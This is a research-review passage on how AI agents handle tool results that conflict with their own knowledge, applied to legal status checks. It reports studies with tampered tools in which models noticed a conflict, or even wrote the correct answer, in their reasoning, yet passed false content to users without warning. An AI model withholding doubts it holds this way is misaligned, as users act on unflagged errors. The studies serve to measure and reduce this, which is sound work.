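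### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Agents rarely disclose conflicts on their own. In the tests with tampered tools, Yang and colleagues checked whether answers that adopted false content also warned the user. Across the search and code tests, 1,085 of 25,659 such answers (4.2%) included a warning. Muse Glimmer 30B gave 727 of those warnings, all in search, where it included a warning in about half of the answers that passed on false content. Without that model, 1.5% of such answers included a warning.

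Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that six models wrote just before their final answers, in runs where the model adopted a plausible false result. The models had often noticed that something was wrong, but only the two Qwen models expose their full reasoning.

| Model | Tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the correct answer | Final answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
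| Qwen3-30B | Web search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Web search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Code executor | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Code executor | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

With the code executor, the smaller Qwen model wrote down the correct number in nearly three quarters of these runs but reported the wrong one without warning the user. Some of the "conflicts" were remarks about rounding or formatting, so the first column of percentages overstates how often the models doubted the result itself. The two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% to 14.6% of cases, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out doubts.

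Yang and colleagues also instructed six models to report conflicts and explain the basis for their answers. This reduced how often the models adopted false content by only 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the tool. An agent can follow the instruction and still adopt the false content, so the adoption rate is a poor measure of whether disclosure improved.

### Identify, solve, escalate

Sun and colleagues measured the steps between noticing a conflict and reporting it. They define "epistemic humility" as the willingness to recognise, act on and communicate uncertainty, and split it into three measures.

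| Measure | What the agent has to do | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Name a specific conflict or missing fact before the final answer | F1 score over tasks with and without a conflict |
| Solve | Make a new tool call after that, never repeat an identical call, and finish with an answer | Share of the tasks in which the agent named a conflict or gap |
| Escalate | Report the specific doubt in the final answer | Share of the conflict tasks that the agent answered wrongly |

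For Identify, precision (P) is the share of flagged tasks that had a conflict, and recall (R) is the share of conflict tasks that the agent flagged. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so it penalises agents that flag every task as well as agents that flag none. Solve measures whether the agent tried to resolve the conflict, not whether it succeeded.

Escalate counts only wrong answers and has no penalty for false alarms, so an agent that attached a detailed doubt to every answer would score 100%. The builder of a legal agent would also need to know how often it casts doubt on correct answers.

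A GPT-5 judge assigned the scores. On samples of 50 items each, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 70% of the Identify labels and 72% of the Escalate labels. The humans agreed with each other on 76% and 85%, respectively, so small differences between scores mean little.

Sun and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent and gives it tools. In the simpler setting, the prompt contained two contradictory passages, much like the situation of an agent that has retrieved both the current section 574b and the 2021 translation.

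| Harness | Model | Wrong answers that reported the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra | Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 68.0% |
| Qwen-Agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 49.3% |
| Qwen-Agent | Qwen3.5-9B | 35.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested |

The researchers kept only questions on which a model had a stable answer of its own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none in this set. GPT-5 received both passages, got nearly all of these questions wrong, and almost never mentioned that the passages disagreed.

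The harder setting used GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three benchmarks in which agents search, read and calculate over many steps, so a conflict could arise during the work. The researchers selected questions where the model gave a wrong answer without tools and stood by it when asked again. A model that learned the old section 574b thoroughly is in the same position.

Claude Code did best at noticing conflicts, with an Identify score of 90.0% on BrowseComp. But it answered about 52 of the 116 conflict questions there wrongly, and it reported no doubt in any of those wrong answers. Across all the combinations, more accurate agents tended to escalate less. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks are partly to blame, because they give an admission of doubt no more credit than a confident error.

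They also found that in runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the correct answer were most frequent in the first tenth of the steps and then fell sharply. A mention doesn't prove that the agent recognised a conflict, since it may have overlooked the correct answer among other names. But in many of these runs, the agent had the correct answer with most of its steps left and did not use it.

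### What a prompt changes

Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions, telling them to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name any conflict, and report remaining doubt in the final answer. The agents still had to give an answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Wrong answers that reported the doubt | Accuracy with a conflict | Accuracy without one |
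|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MoNaCo | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% | 50.2% → 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MoNaCo | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% | 14.0% → 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MoNaCo | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% | 42.4% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp | 0.0% → 3.9% | 55.2% → 56.0% | 44.0% → 48.0% |

Out of every 100 conflict questions in MoNaCo, GPT-5 answered about 30 correctly and 70 wrongly without the prompt, and flagged one of the wrong answers. With the prompt, it answered 23 correctly and 77 wrongly, and flagged about 47 of the wrong ones. The prompt therefore led to seven fewer correct answers but reduced the number of unflagged wrong answers from 69 to 30. These counts are rough because MoNaCo gives partial credit for numbers that are close. For a legal agent, this tradeoff would often be worthwhile, since unflagged errors are the ones a user acts on without checking.

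The last column weakens the case for the prompt. On MoNaCo, accuracy also fell on questions without a known conflict, by 13 points for GPT-5, and a legal agent will answer many more of these than questions with a known conflict. On BrowseComp, the prompt barely changed what Claude Code told the user. Sun and colleagues tried only one wording and did not test whether the prompt's effects were statistically significant.

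### Withholding an answer

An agent can also withhold the answer and pass the question to a person, instead of answering with a warning. In Demir's *Commit or Abstain?*, Jev was the model least likely to pick a holding when the right one was missing, but it also declined 26.2% of the items that did have a right answer. In practice, a lawyer would needlessly check about one in four such cases.

Demir then combined two models in an "agreement gate". Gemini 3.8 Flash answers the question, and the system accepts its answer only if Perplexity's decision model picks the same option. Otherwise a person reviews the item. On 3,720 items, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct results fell slightly, from 78.5% to 78.0%, and the second model added about 1% to the cost.

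Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. Demir calls this ratio k and scores each system by:

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

The table applies the score to the percentages above, so the costs are per 100 items.

| k | Gemini alone | With the agreement gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

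The gate is the better choice once a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. When a wrong citation is 10 times as bad (k = 10), the best settings for most pairs of models sent more than half of all items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of k in legal research and argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose how cautious the system is. Within one firm, k could differ between a draft memo and a court filing.

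The gate works because the two models often fail on different items, but after a change in the law they are more likely to make the same mistake. Two models with training data up to mid-2024 would both answer that a signed letter from the tenant is required, and the gate would accept that answer. Demir also did not test overruled cases. For questions of legal status, the second opinion should therefore come from a source more recent than either model's training data.

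### Too much doubt

Instructions to be careful can make an agent useless on easy questions. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unemployment benefit decisions, using training materials from Colorado's labor department. Some cases were clear, while others lacked a fact that the rules require. In one incomplete case, a worker resigns after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. One requirement is that the worker objected to the cut, and the case doesn't mention whether they did.

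Four AI platforms had the statutes and official guidance, but when cases lacked necessary information, they handled only 15% correctly on average because they made a decision anyway. More elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to withhold a decision in such cases, helped, but also led the platforms to withhold decisions in clear cases.

A checklist worked better. The system extracts the facts from the case, lists the legal requirements, and marks each requirement that no fact supports. It decides only if nothing is marked, and otherwise reports what is missing. This method reached 89% accuracy over all the cases. An agent can handle a conflict about legal status with a similar list that includes the as-of date, the version, and whether the source covers court decisions. It can then report a specific gap, such as an unknown date for the tenant's email, instead of general doubt.

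### How readers respond to doubt

A stated doubt helps readers only if it appears on the answers that warrant it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) showed this with 210 people who judged recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI that can see the pieces picks one and reports what it did. In four of the five conditions, participants could not see the AI's board and had to judge from its message whether it had picked the right piece.

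When people saw only the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from correct ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece and hedged the moves they knew were wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. An agent can't hedge that accurately, because it doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

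Puzzles are very different from leases, and participants faced no consequences for judging badly. But the result is a good reason to tie each warning to a conflict the agent has found.

Reviews of earlier experiments differ on whether hedging helps. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes experiments in which such phrases led users to check the information themselves or rely less on wrong suggestions. A legal agent's hedge should lead users to check, which is easier when the answer names the gazette or court order to look up.

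Explaining the doubt at length may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice. Some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, some an explanation of its verdict, and some neither. The three groups were about equally confident, between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Participants were only 0.2 to 0.4 points less confident when the AI's stated certainty was low than when it was high. A reader who skims may barely register "low certainty", so the agent should put the practical consequence first, such as "send a signed letter" or "don't resign yet".

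An agent that leaves out caveats also can't count on users to be cautious on their own. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI answers were much less willing to withhold an answer, and more confident in the answers they gave. Offering money for accuracy did not restore their caution.

There is less evidence about lawyers. The surveys of probability words cover advice from other lawyers, not from AI. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across made-up citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, and those who had come across none rated theirs at 2.8. The students rated themselves at a single point in time, so the difference may arise because careful students find more false citations. If experience does lead people to check more,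 clear disclosure matters most for users who have not yet seen their agent make a mistake.

### When to pause before acting

An agent with authority to act can also stop and ask the user. Asking takes the user's time and attention, so the agent should first compare the losses and look for a step that is safe under both claims. In the auditor's case, where the loss was 1.2 million euros, an agent unsure which liability cap applies could pay the 1 million due under either version, hold back the disputed 200,000 euros, and ask only about that amount.

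It should pause in three situations:

- The user has a fact that would change the answer, such as the date on which the tenant sent the email.
- The next step is lawful or sensible under only one of the two claims, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would harm someone else. An eviction suit that relies on the missing signature is an example.
- The agent's permission to act depends on the disputed status, as when a reported repeal would allow it to share a client's records.

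The agent doesn't need to pause before looking up a second source or preparing a draft, because neither commits the user to anything. It also shouldn't stop all its work because one question is unresolved. While it waits for the landlord to decide about the suit, it can still collect the lease and the correspondence.

When there is a deadline, pausing to ask can cause the loss the pause was meant to prevent. If the tenant can object only until the end of March, an agent that raises the question on 31 March leaves no time for a letter. The agent should ask as soon as it finds the conflict, state when it needs a reply, and prepare both the signed letter and the email so that the tenant only has to choose. If no reply comes, it needs a default that the tenant agreed to earlier, such as sending the email on the last day.

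Without such rules, agents will probably ask too rarely. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%, and both models acted without asking on most of the turns where their uncertainty was highest. A useful question is short and specific: "Did you send the email before or after 1 January 2025? The answer determines whether you needed a signature."

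## Building the rule into an agent

Ordinary code can reliably do much of the procedure, such as comparing dates and updating odds. The language model still has to read the sources, and models tend to pass on whatever a tool returns. A builder can try to change that tendency through the prompt, the content of the tool's replies, further training, or changes to the model's internal calculations while it writes. A builder using a commercial model over the internet controls the prompt and the tool's replies, can sometimes pay for further training, and can rarely change the internal calculations.

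### Three instructions

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models and repeated their tests with tampered tools:

- **Compare:** before answering, compare the tool's main claim with prior knowledge and the constraints of the task.
- **Verify:** if the result conflicts with prior knowledge, make one substantially different follow-up query that looks for independent counterevidence.
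- **Disclose:** if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user the competing claims, the basis for each, and which one the answer uses.

In the table, the first figure is accuracy when the tool returned correct content, and the second is the adoption rate when it returned plausible false content.

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
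| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the "verify" instruction because agents given it adopted fewer false results from every tool, with almost no loss of accuracy. But they still passed on seven in ten false search results.

The drop in search accuracy under the "compare" instruction came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% when the results were correct. The other five models stayed at about 95% on average. Qwen3-30B probably searched less often under "compare", since it received false results on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with 381 under "verify".

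"Compare" has another drawback for law. It lowered adoption by 12.6 points on facts that never change but by only 4.3 points on fast-changing facts, where the model's own knowledge is less useful. When a statute has changed since the cutoff, an instruction to consult prior knowledge could lead the model to defend the old rule. A legal version of "verify" should therefore give the model's knowledge a date and name the place to look:

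> Your knowledge of the law ends in mid-2024. If a source contradicts it, treat your answer as the law as of mid-2024. Look for the change in the official gazette, and for court orders in the court's own records. If you cannot confirm either version, tell the user what is missing.

Nobody has tested this wording, and small differences in wording can matter. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested three other prompts on 542 factual questions, controlling whether the tool was right and recording what each model answered without it. When the tool was wrong, a warning that it might be unreliable led Llama 3.1 8B to keep 13 percentage points more of the correct answers it had given without the tool. But with the same warning, the model used correct tool results 7 points less often, and it declined to answer 61 points less often when the tool returned an error message. Another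 prompt, which let the model withhold an answer and flag the disagreement, cut its use of correct tool results from 88% to 24%.

Only three of the 12 combinations of prompt and model improved resistance to wrong results under all three wordings the researchers tried. Even removing a procedural note that the tool could not be called again made Llama use correct results 9.3 points less often. These were small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to wording. A builder should still test the exact prompt on the exact model, with both correct and incorrect tool results.

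### What a second lookup has to find

The test by Yang and colleagues put "verify" at a disadvantage, because their software falsified the follow-up searches too. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) examined how much a second check helps when correct evidence is available. Their agents answered questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. Software altered what the tool returned, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong store, but left the table unchanged.

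In the main comparison, the software altered only the first relevant result, so later calls returned correct data. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of 118 tasks in one attempt. When it ran each task twice and the system used the second answer, it solved all of them. When the second attempt received the first answer with instructions to check it, it solved 90%, and adding a checklist of common errors raised this to 97%. Human graders rescored 20 of the tasks and found no difference between the plain repeat and the instruction to check, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain. The second attempt roughly doubled the running time, from 17 seconds to between 34 and 40.

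A more controlled test with public tables isolated the effect of the evidence. With correct data, a fresh attempt succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and a review of the first attempt in 47 of 48. When the software altered the data again, neither ever succeeded. In another test, the software altered later results at random. In 101 of 1,572 runs, agents made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned altered data.

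An outdated statute database is like the altered data here, so the second lookup has to go to a different source, such as the official gazette. The builder's software can also make that lookup itself instead of leaving it to the model. In a side experiment by Varlamov and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B handled the tool call properly in 99.2% of cases when the software prescribed the tool and the format, but in 32.8% when the model could choose freely, because it often wrote invalid arguments.

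### The same problem in programming

Programmers face a similar conflict when a software library changes a function after a model's training cutoff. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such changes from eight Python libraries and asked 11 models, all trained before the changes, to write code that used the updated functions. The models received a short description of the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation.

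With the description alone, 74.6% of the programs attempted to use the update, and 42.6% of those ran. Full documentation raised the figures to 92.9% and 66.4%. When the models also reasoned before writing code and then checked it against the documentation, the share that ran rose to about 74%.

Functions that kept their name but changed in detail were the hardest. With documentation, 58.2% of attempts at these ran, compared with about 77% where a different function had replaced the old one. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change inside a familiar function conflicts more strongly with what the model learned. The amendment to section 574b is this kind of change, since it kept the section number and almost all the text. A legal agent should therefore get the complete current wording, not only a notice that something changed.

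Models can also ignore a notice. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told three small Llama models that a function or operator in their code was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models mostly kept using it. But the notices were invented, and some were implausible, such as one retiring a basic Python operator, so ignoring them was sometimes sensible.

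Mistakes can show up sooner in programming than in law. A program with an outdated function often fails as soon as someone runs it, while a tenant who objects in the wrong form may learn of the mistake only when the landlord goes to court.

### What a status tool should return

Whoever runs the status tool can also help the agent by adding information to each reply. Yang and colleagues labeled every false search result and told the models to consider the label. The adoption rate was 75.4% without labels, 70.3% with "low" reliability labels and 74.9% with "high" ones. Labels naming the source lowered it to between 71.1% for X and 72.4% for Wikipedia.

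The Reuters and Reddit labels had almost the same effect, which suggests that the models responded more to the instruction than to the source's reputation. Without the instruction, no label had a significant effect. Yang and colleagues tested the labels only on false results, so nobody knows how many correct results a "low" label would lead models to reject.

A label is also less useful to a builder than the facts behind it. The tool's reply should state what the tool covers, because models draw conclusions about things the tool didn't check. In one test described in *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that did not check whether the reported locations were physically possible, and then said the evidence was "in full alignment". In another, it reported no sign of a payment schedule after using a tool that returned only data on exemptions. An agent makes the same mistake if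 it finds no court order in a database of statutes and concludes that none exists.

The status tool's reply also needs a value for "unclear". *LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes in software libraries, lists a function as present in a version only if both the official documentation and the running software include it. If only one does, the benchmark marks the entry ambiguous. A status tool could likewise return "unclear" when a provision's consolidated text and its amendment record disagree.

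The table specifies a reply and fills it in for the tenant who objected by email on 20 February 2025. The query time and the date of the last update are invented.

| Field | Why the agent needs it | Reply for section 574b |
|---|---|---|
| Provision and as-of date | To confirm that the lookup answered the right question | German Civil Code, section 574b(1), on 20 February 2025 |
| Status | To choose from a fixed list that includes "unknown" | In force, as amended |
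| Basis | To distinguish a recorded change from a silent record | Recorded change |
| Dates | To select the version for the as-of date | Current wording since 1 January 2025; previous wording until 31 December 2024 |
| Text | To show what changed | "in Textform" (in text form) replaced "schriftlich" (in writing); full current wording attached |
| Amending instrument | To confirm the change elsewhere | Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, Federal Law Gazette, 29 October 2024 |
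| Source | To judge reliability and to recognise copies | Consolidated text in a statute database, based on the Federal Law Gazette |
| Time of the check | To find the period that the record does not cover | Query on 28 February 2025; last database update on 21 February 2025 |
| Known gaps | To avoid reading silence as evidence | Court decisions; amendments published after 21 February 2025 |

Most of these fields are used directly in the calculation. The basis determines whether the software uses the odds formula for a reported change or the one for silence. The source shows whether a second website merely repeats the first. The gaps determine when silence should not count as evidence. If a search of the Code of Federal Regulations had returned such a reply about the American non-compete ban, the gaps field would have listed court orders, and the software would have searched for them before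 relying on the published text.

A failed lookup should return "unknown", never "no change recorded". Having the software convert errors to "unknown" is safer than passing the error message to the model. Varlamov and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer after 89% of "service unavailable" messages but after only 43% of timeouts, although the tool had returned no information in either case.

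Nobody has measured how much these fields would improve an agent's answers about the law. In Shah and colleagues' test, labelling the record as unverified brought back false alarms, so the software should respond to the gaps field by starting another lookup, rather than relying on the model to interpret the warning.

### Training a model to resist

Training can change how a model responds to tool results in general. Yang and colleagues tried four methods:

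- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example runs. One set had 194 successful runs with correct search results, and another added 64 in which the model resisted a false result.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same false result and makes the reply that resists it more likely. This set had 327 pairs.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) lets the model produce several answers to each question and reinforces the correct ones, whether the tool was right or wrong. It used 452 questions.
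- Distillation trains one model to match the word probabilities of another, the teacher.

The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy with correct search results, then the change in the adoption rate with false ones. A useful method would keep the first figure near zero and make the second clearly negative.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
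| Fine-tuning, with resisted false results | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models without a large loss of accuracy, and its effect was small. When Yang and colleagues tried distillation on a smaller Gemma model, its accuracy when the results were correct fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly.

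The training sets were tiny, and Qwen3-30B produced the examples for fine-tuning and DPO. The other two models were therefore trained on another model's behaviour, which may be why fine-tuning harmed them more. A more basic difficulty is that a plausible false result looks just like a true one. Training can easily make a model accept tool results more or less often overall, but to tell true results from false ones, the model must be able to estimate when its own answer is reliable.

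Varlamov and colleagues had some success with training that mixed correct and incorrect tool results in equal numbers. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B kept 14.3 points more of its correct answers when the tool was wrong, and Gemma 2 9B kept 17.0 points more, with no significant loss in their use of correct results. The same training made Mistral 7B rely less on tools in general. It kept 41.8 points more of its correct answers but used correct tool results 27.6 points less often. Qwen2.5 7B did not improve.

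For law, the training examples would also need dates. A model trained on 2024 examples to insist on a signed letter would be wrong from January 2025 onward. A useful set would pair cases where the tool reports a real amendment with cases where it returns outdated text. The builder would have to retrain whenever the underlying model changed.

### Context-aware decoding

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Context-aware decoding, an earlier remedy from Shi and colleagues, changes these probabilities at each step. The software runs the model once with the document and once without it, and then scores each token y by:

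score(y) = p_with(y) × (p_with(y) / p_without(y))^α

Tokens that the document makes more likely gain weight, and α sets how much. The method then rescales the scores to add up to 100%. Suppose a model trained before the amendment gives "email" a probability of 10% without the document and 60% after reading the new section 574b, and gives "signed letter" the rest. With α = 1, "email" scores 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 3.6 and "signed letter" scores 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.18, so the probability of "email", the correct answer, rises from 60% to 95%.

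Suppose a newer model knows the current rule and gives "signed letter" a probability of only 10%, but a search returns the 2021 translation, which raises it to 60%. The same arithmetic then raises the probability of this wrong answer to 95%. The method amplifies whatever the document contains, so it makes a tool's error more likely to reach the user.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested this by giving models false passages on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Across four models, ordinary decoding gave the right answer in 1.0% to 5.3% of cases and context-aware decoding in less than 1%. Context-aware decoding also did worse than ordinary decoding when the passage was right and the model wrong, because it made answers run on or stop too early. *CoCoA* (2025), which proposes a later variant, attributes part of the problem to the fixed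 α, which overcorrects when the document and the model already agree.

Jiang and colleagues let the push go in either direction. At each step, their method compares the model's highest token probability with and without the document. It moves towards the document if the document raises that probability, and otherwise back towards the model's own answer. This raised accuracy with false passages to between 15.8% and 33.3%, with little or no loss when the passage was right.

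The method still gets at least two thirds of the false passages wrong. Like the probability rule in *ClashEval*, it also relies on the model's certainty, which can be high for an outdated rule. Researchers are still refining this family of methods, most recently in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

### Steering between the two sources

Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next while it reads and writes. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to some behaviour, called a direction, and then add or subtract it. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found one that shifts a model between the context and its trained knowledge:

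1. They collected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after reading a false statement. One example asks for the capital of France after a sentence that names Lyon.
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, with and without the false statement, and averaged each set.
3. They picked the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the direction v.
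4. When the model answered a new question, they replaced the activation h at that layer with h + αv. A positive α favours trained knowledge, and a negative α favours the context.

They tried this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters. On a set of questions with altered passages, steering towards trained knowledge raised the share of answers that matched it from 33–47%, depending on the model, to 55–81%. Steering towards the context raised the share that matched the passage from 37–53% to 56–65%. The direction also worked on other data sets, though unevenly. Llama 3.1 8B's share of answers from trained knowledge rose from 15.8% to 83.9% on one, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another.

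The result suggests that models have something like a single control for which source to use, but the control does not indicate which source is right. Lou and colleagues also steered the models towards the context on tasks with retrieved documents. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82% on a benchmark with deliberately false documents, where following the document counted as success. On a benchmark of ordinary search results, some of them outdated or only partly relevant, it rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%. The same steering would make an agent that had retrieved the 2021 translation more likely to demand a signed letter.

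Steering also causes some errors when there is no conflict. On questions Llama had answered correctly without any passage, accuracy fell from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the data set and the direction of steering.

Yang and colleagues tried a different direction, computed from the difference between true and falsified results of the code executor. A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a number the model had accepted was true or false, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. With mild steering, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false numbers (45%, down from 58%) and gave slightly more correct answers (29%, up from 23%). At four times that strength, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy when the executor's results were correct dropped from 100% to 10%. Steering did not consistently improve the accuracy of the other two models.

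Arithmetic is an easier case because a model can often work out the result itself. If a law changed after the model's training cutoff, its activations would be unlikely to show whether the new wording is genuine. These signals may also be specific to one subject. Bae and colleagues trained a classifier on factual questions to detect whether an answer came from the model's trained knowledge or from the prompt. Its performance on programming was mostly close to chance, although it reached 80.65% in some layers of the largest model.

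### What to adopt now

Most of the measures worth adopting now are in the software around the model. Date-filtered retrieval comes first, because it had the largest measured effect on legal questions. The status reply comes next. It is easy to add if the data already exists, and the odds calculation depends on it. The software should also handle the bookkeeping and start the second lookup itself when a reported status contradicts the model's earlier answer.

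A "verify" instruction that names a source is worth including because it adds only one sentence to the prompt and an occasional extra query, but it can't replace a lookup by the software. A "disclose" instruction is also worth including for the user's sake, even though it hardly lowers adoption. The agreement gate and the stronger prompt that asks an agent to look for contrary evidence are for tasks where an unflagged error would have serious consequences.

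Training is an option for a team that runs its own open-weight model and has several hundred checked examples of legal conflicts, including some where the tool is right and some where it is wrong. The team should expect results to vary by model, and should drop the trained version if it starts to reject correct reports of amendments.

Context-aware decoding is unsuitable for any tool that can be out of date, which includes every statute database. Steering is still at the research stage. It needs access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models do not normally give, and Lou and colleagues set its strength, α, only once for each model. A natural next experiment would set α for each question from the calculated odds, so that the push towards the tool is strong when the tool reports a change and weak when its record shows none. Even then, the agent would depend on the same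 error rates as the procedure in code, which is much simpler.

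## Testing how an agent handles such conflicts

Nobody has tested the dated "verify" instruction or the status reply on legal questions, so a builder who adopts them has to measure their effects. Existing legal benchmarks help only a little, because few record which version of the law an answer relies on.

### What legal benchmarks leave out

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which presents a benchmark of Thai court cases, also examines 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, the reference answers cite statutes at least in part, but only 10 date every question and only 9 identify the version of the statute. By the paper's count, none grades a model on the version.

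That count seems slightly too strict. Prior and colleagues score whether an answer applied the right version, and *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether models can identify which version of a statute was in force on a given date. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether they can choose the version that governs a dispute when the statute has changed since the events. All three are recent, and most older benchmarks treat the governing rule as fixed, as *CALRK-Bench* (2026) points out.

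A benchmark that checks only section numbers can't detect an outdated answer, because an amended section can keep its number, as section 574b did. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the right sections in their current wording instead of the wording that governed the case, scores fell by 0.25 points on a 10-point scale for amended sections and 0.79 for repealed ones.

Even the benchmarks with dates don't group questions by what the model would have answered on its own. LEGAL-LINK-EU, for example, compares accuracy with correct and altered documents, but its totals mix questions the model knew the answer to with questions where it guessed. A test of conflicts has to separate these two groups and score what the agent tells the user.

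### Collecting legal changes

The builder starts with an amendment record and picks changes from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model is probably wrong about the later changes, while a current database is right. It is probably right about the earlier ones, so the builder can use them to test what happens when the tool returns an outdated text. The list should also include court orders, partial amendments and provisions not yet in force, since a test with only amended wording would miss cases like the American non-compete rule.

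Few laws may have changed recently. Prior and colleagues could not build a set of questions on several provisions at once for the period after November 2024 because too few provisions had changed. Test builders with the same problem can add more statutes, or write several questions about one amendment and treat them as a cluster when calculating uncertainty.

A change in wording may leave the rule the same. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give two Thai examples:

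- The rule on dividing marital property after a divorce used to mention "the man and the woman" and now refers to each spouse. The equal split is the same.
- A bankruptcy rule used to protect certain buyers from "the two preceding sections". An amendment replaced those words with "Section 115", and buyers affected by section 114 lost their protection.

Outdated or anachronistic wording lowered scores by 0.45 points on 428 questions where the rule had changed, but did not lower them on 331 questions where only the wording had changed. The size of the edit was a poor guide to whether the rule had changed, so a person has to sort the changes. Wording-only changes are worth keeping as controls to test whether the agent reports a conflict when both texts lead to the same answer.

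Each question about a change in the law also needs a paired question dated before the change. In the tenant's case, the tenant would email the objection on 20 November 2024, when it still needed a signature. An agent that always applies the newest text gets only the February question right, and one that always applies the old rule gets only the November question right. Only an agent that checks the date gets both right, so the builder should report the number of pairs answered correctly as well as the number of questions.

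The test should include some events that happened before the law changed but are governed by the newer version. The law in force at the time of the events generally applies, but *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* notes exceptions, such as when a newer provision fills a gap or protects a party better. The Rostock blood sample is another exception. Without such cases, an agent could pass by always choosing the version in force on the day of the event.

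### Recording the model's own answer

The model first answers every question several times without tools. Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer if it was correct in at least two of three attempts. Sun and colleagues asked each question in both open and multiple-choice formats, and kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed.

The two-of-three rule works badly on yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses independently each time has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three right, compared with about 16% when there are four equally likely options. Many legal questions are close to yes-or-no, so the builder should ask for the rule and its start date as well as the outcome. If a model answers "the email is valid" but can't name the rule, that should not count as knowledge.

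Questions on which the model's answers vary belong in a separate group. Grouping them with the wrong answers would make the agent look better at correcting itself, because a model switches to the right answer more easily when it had no settled answer.

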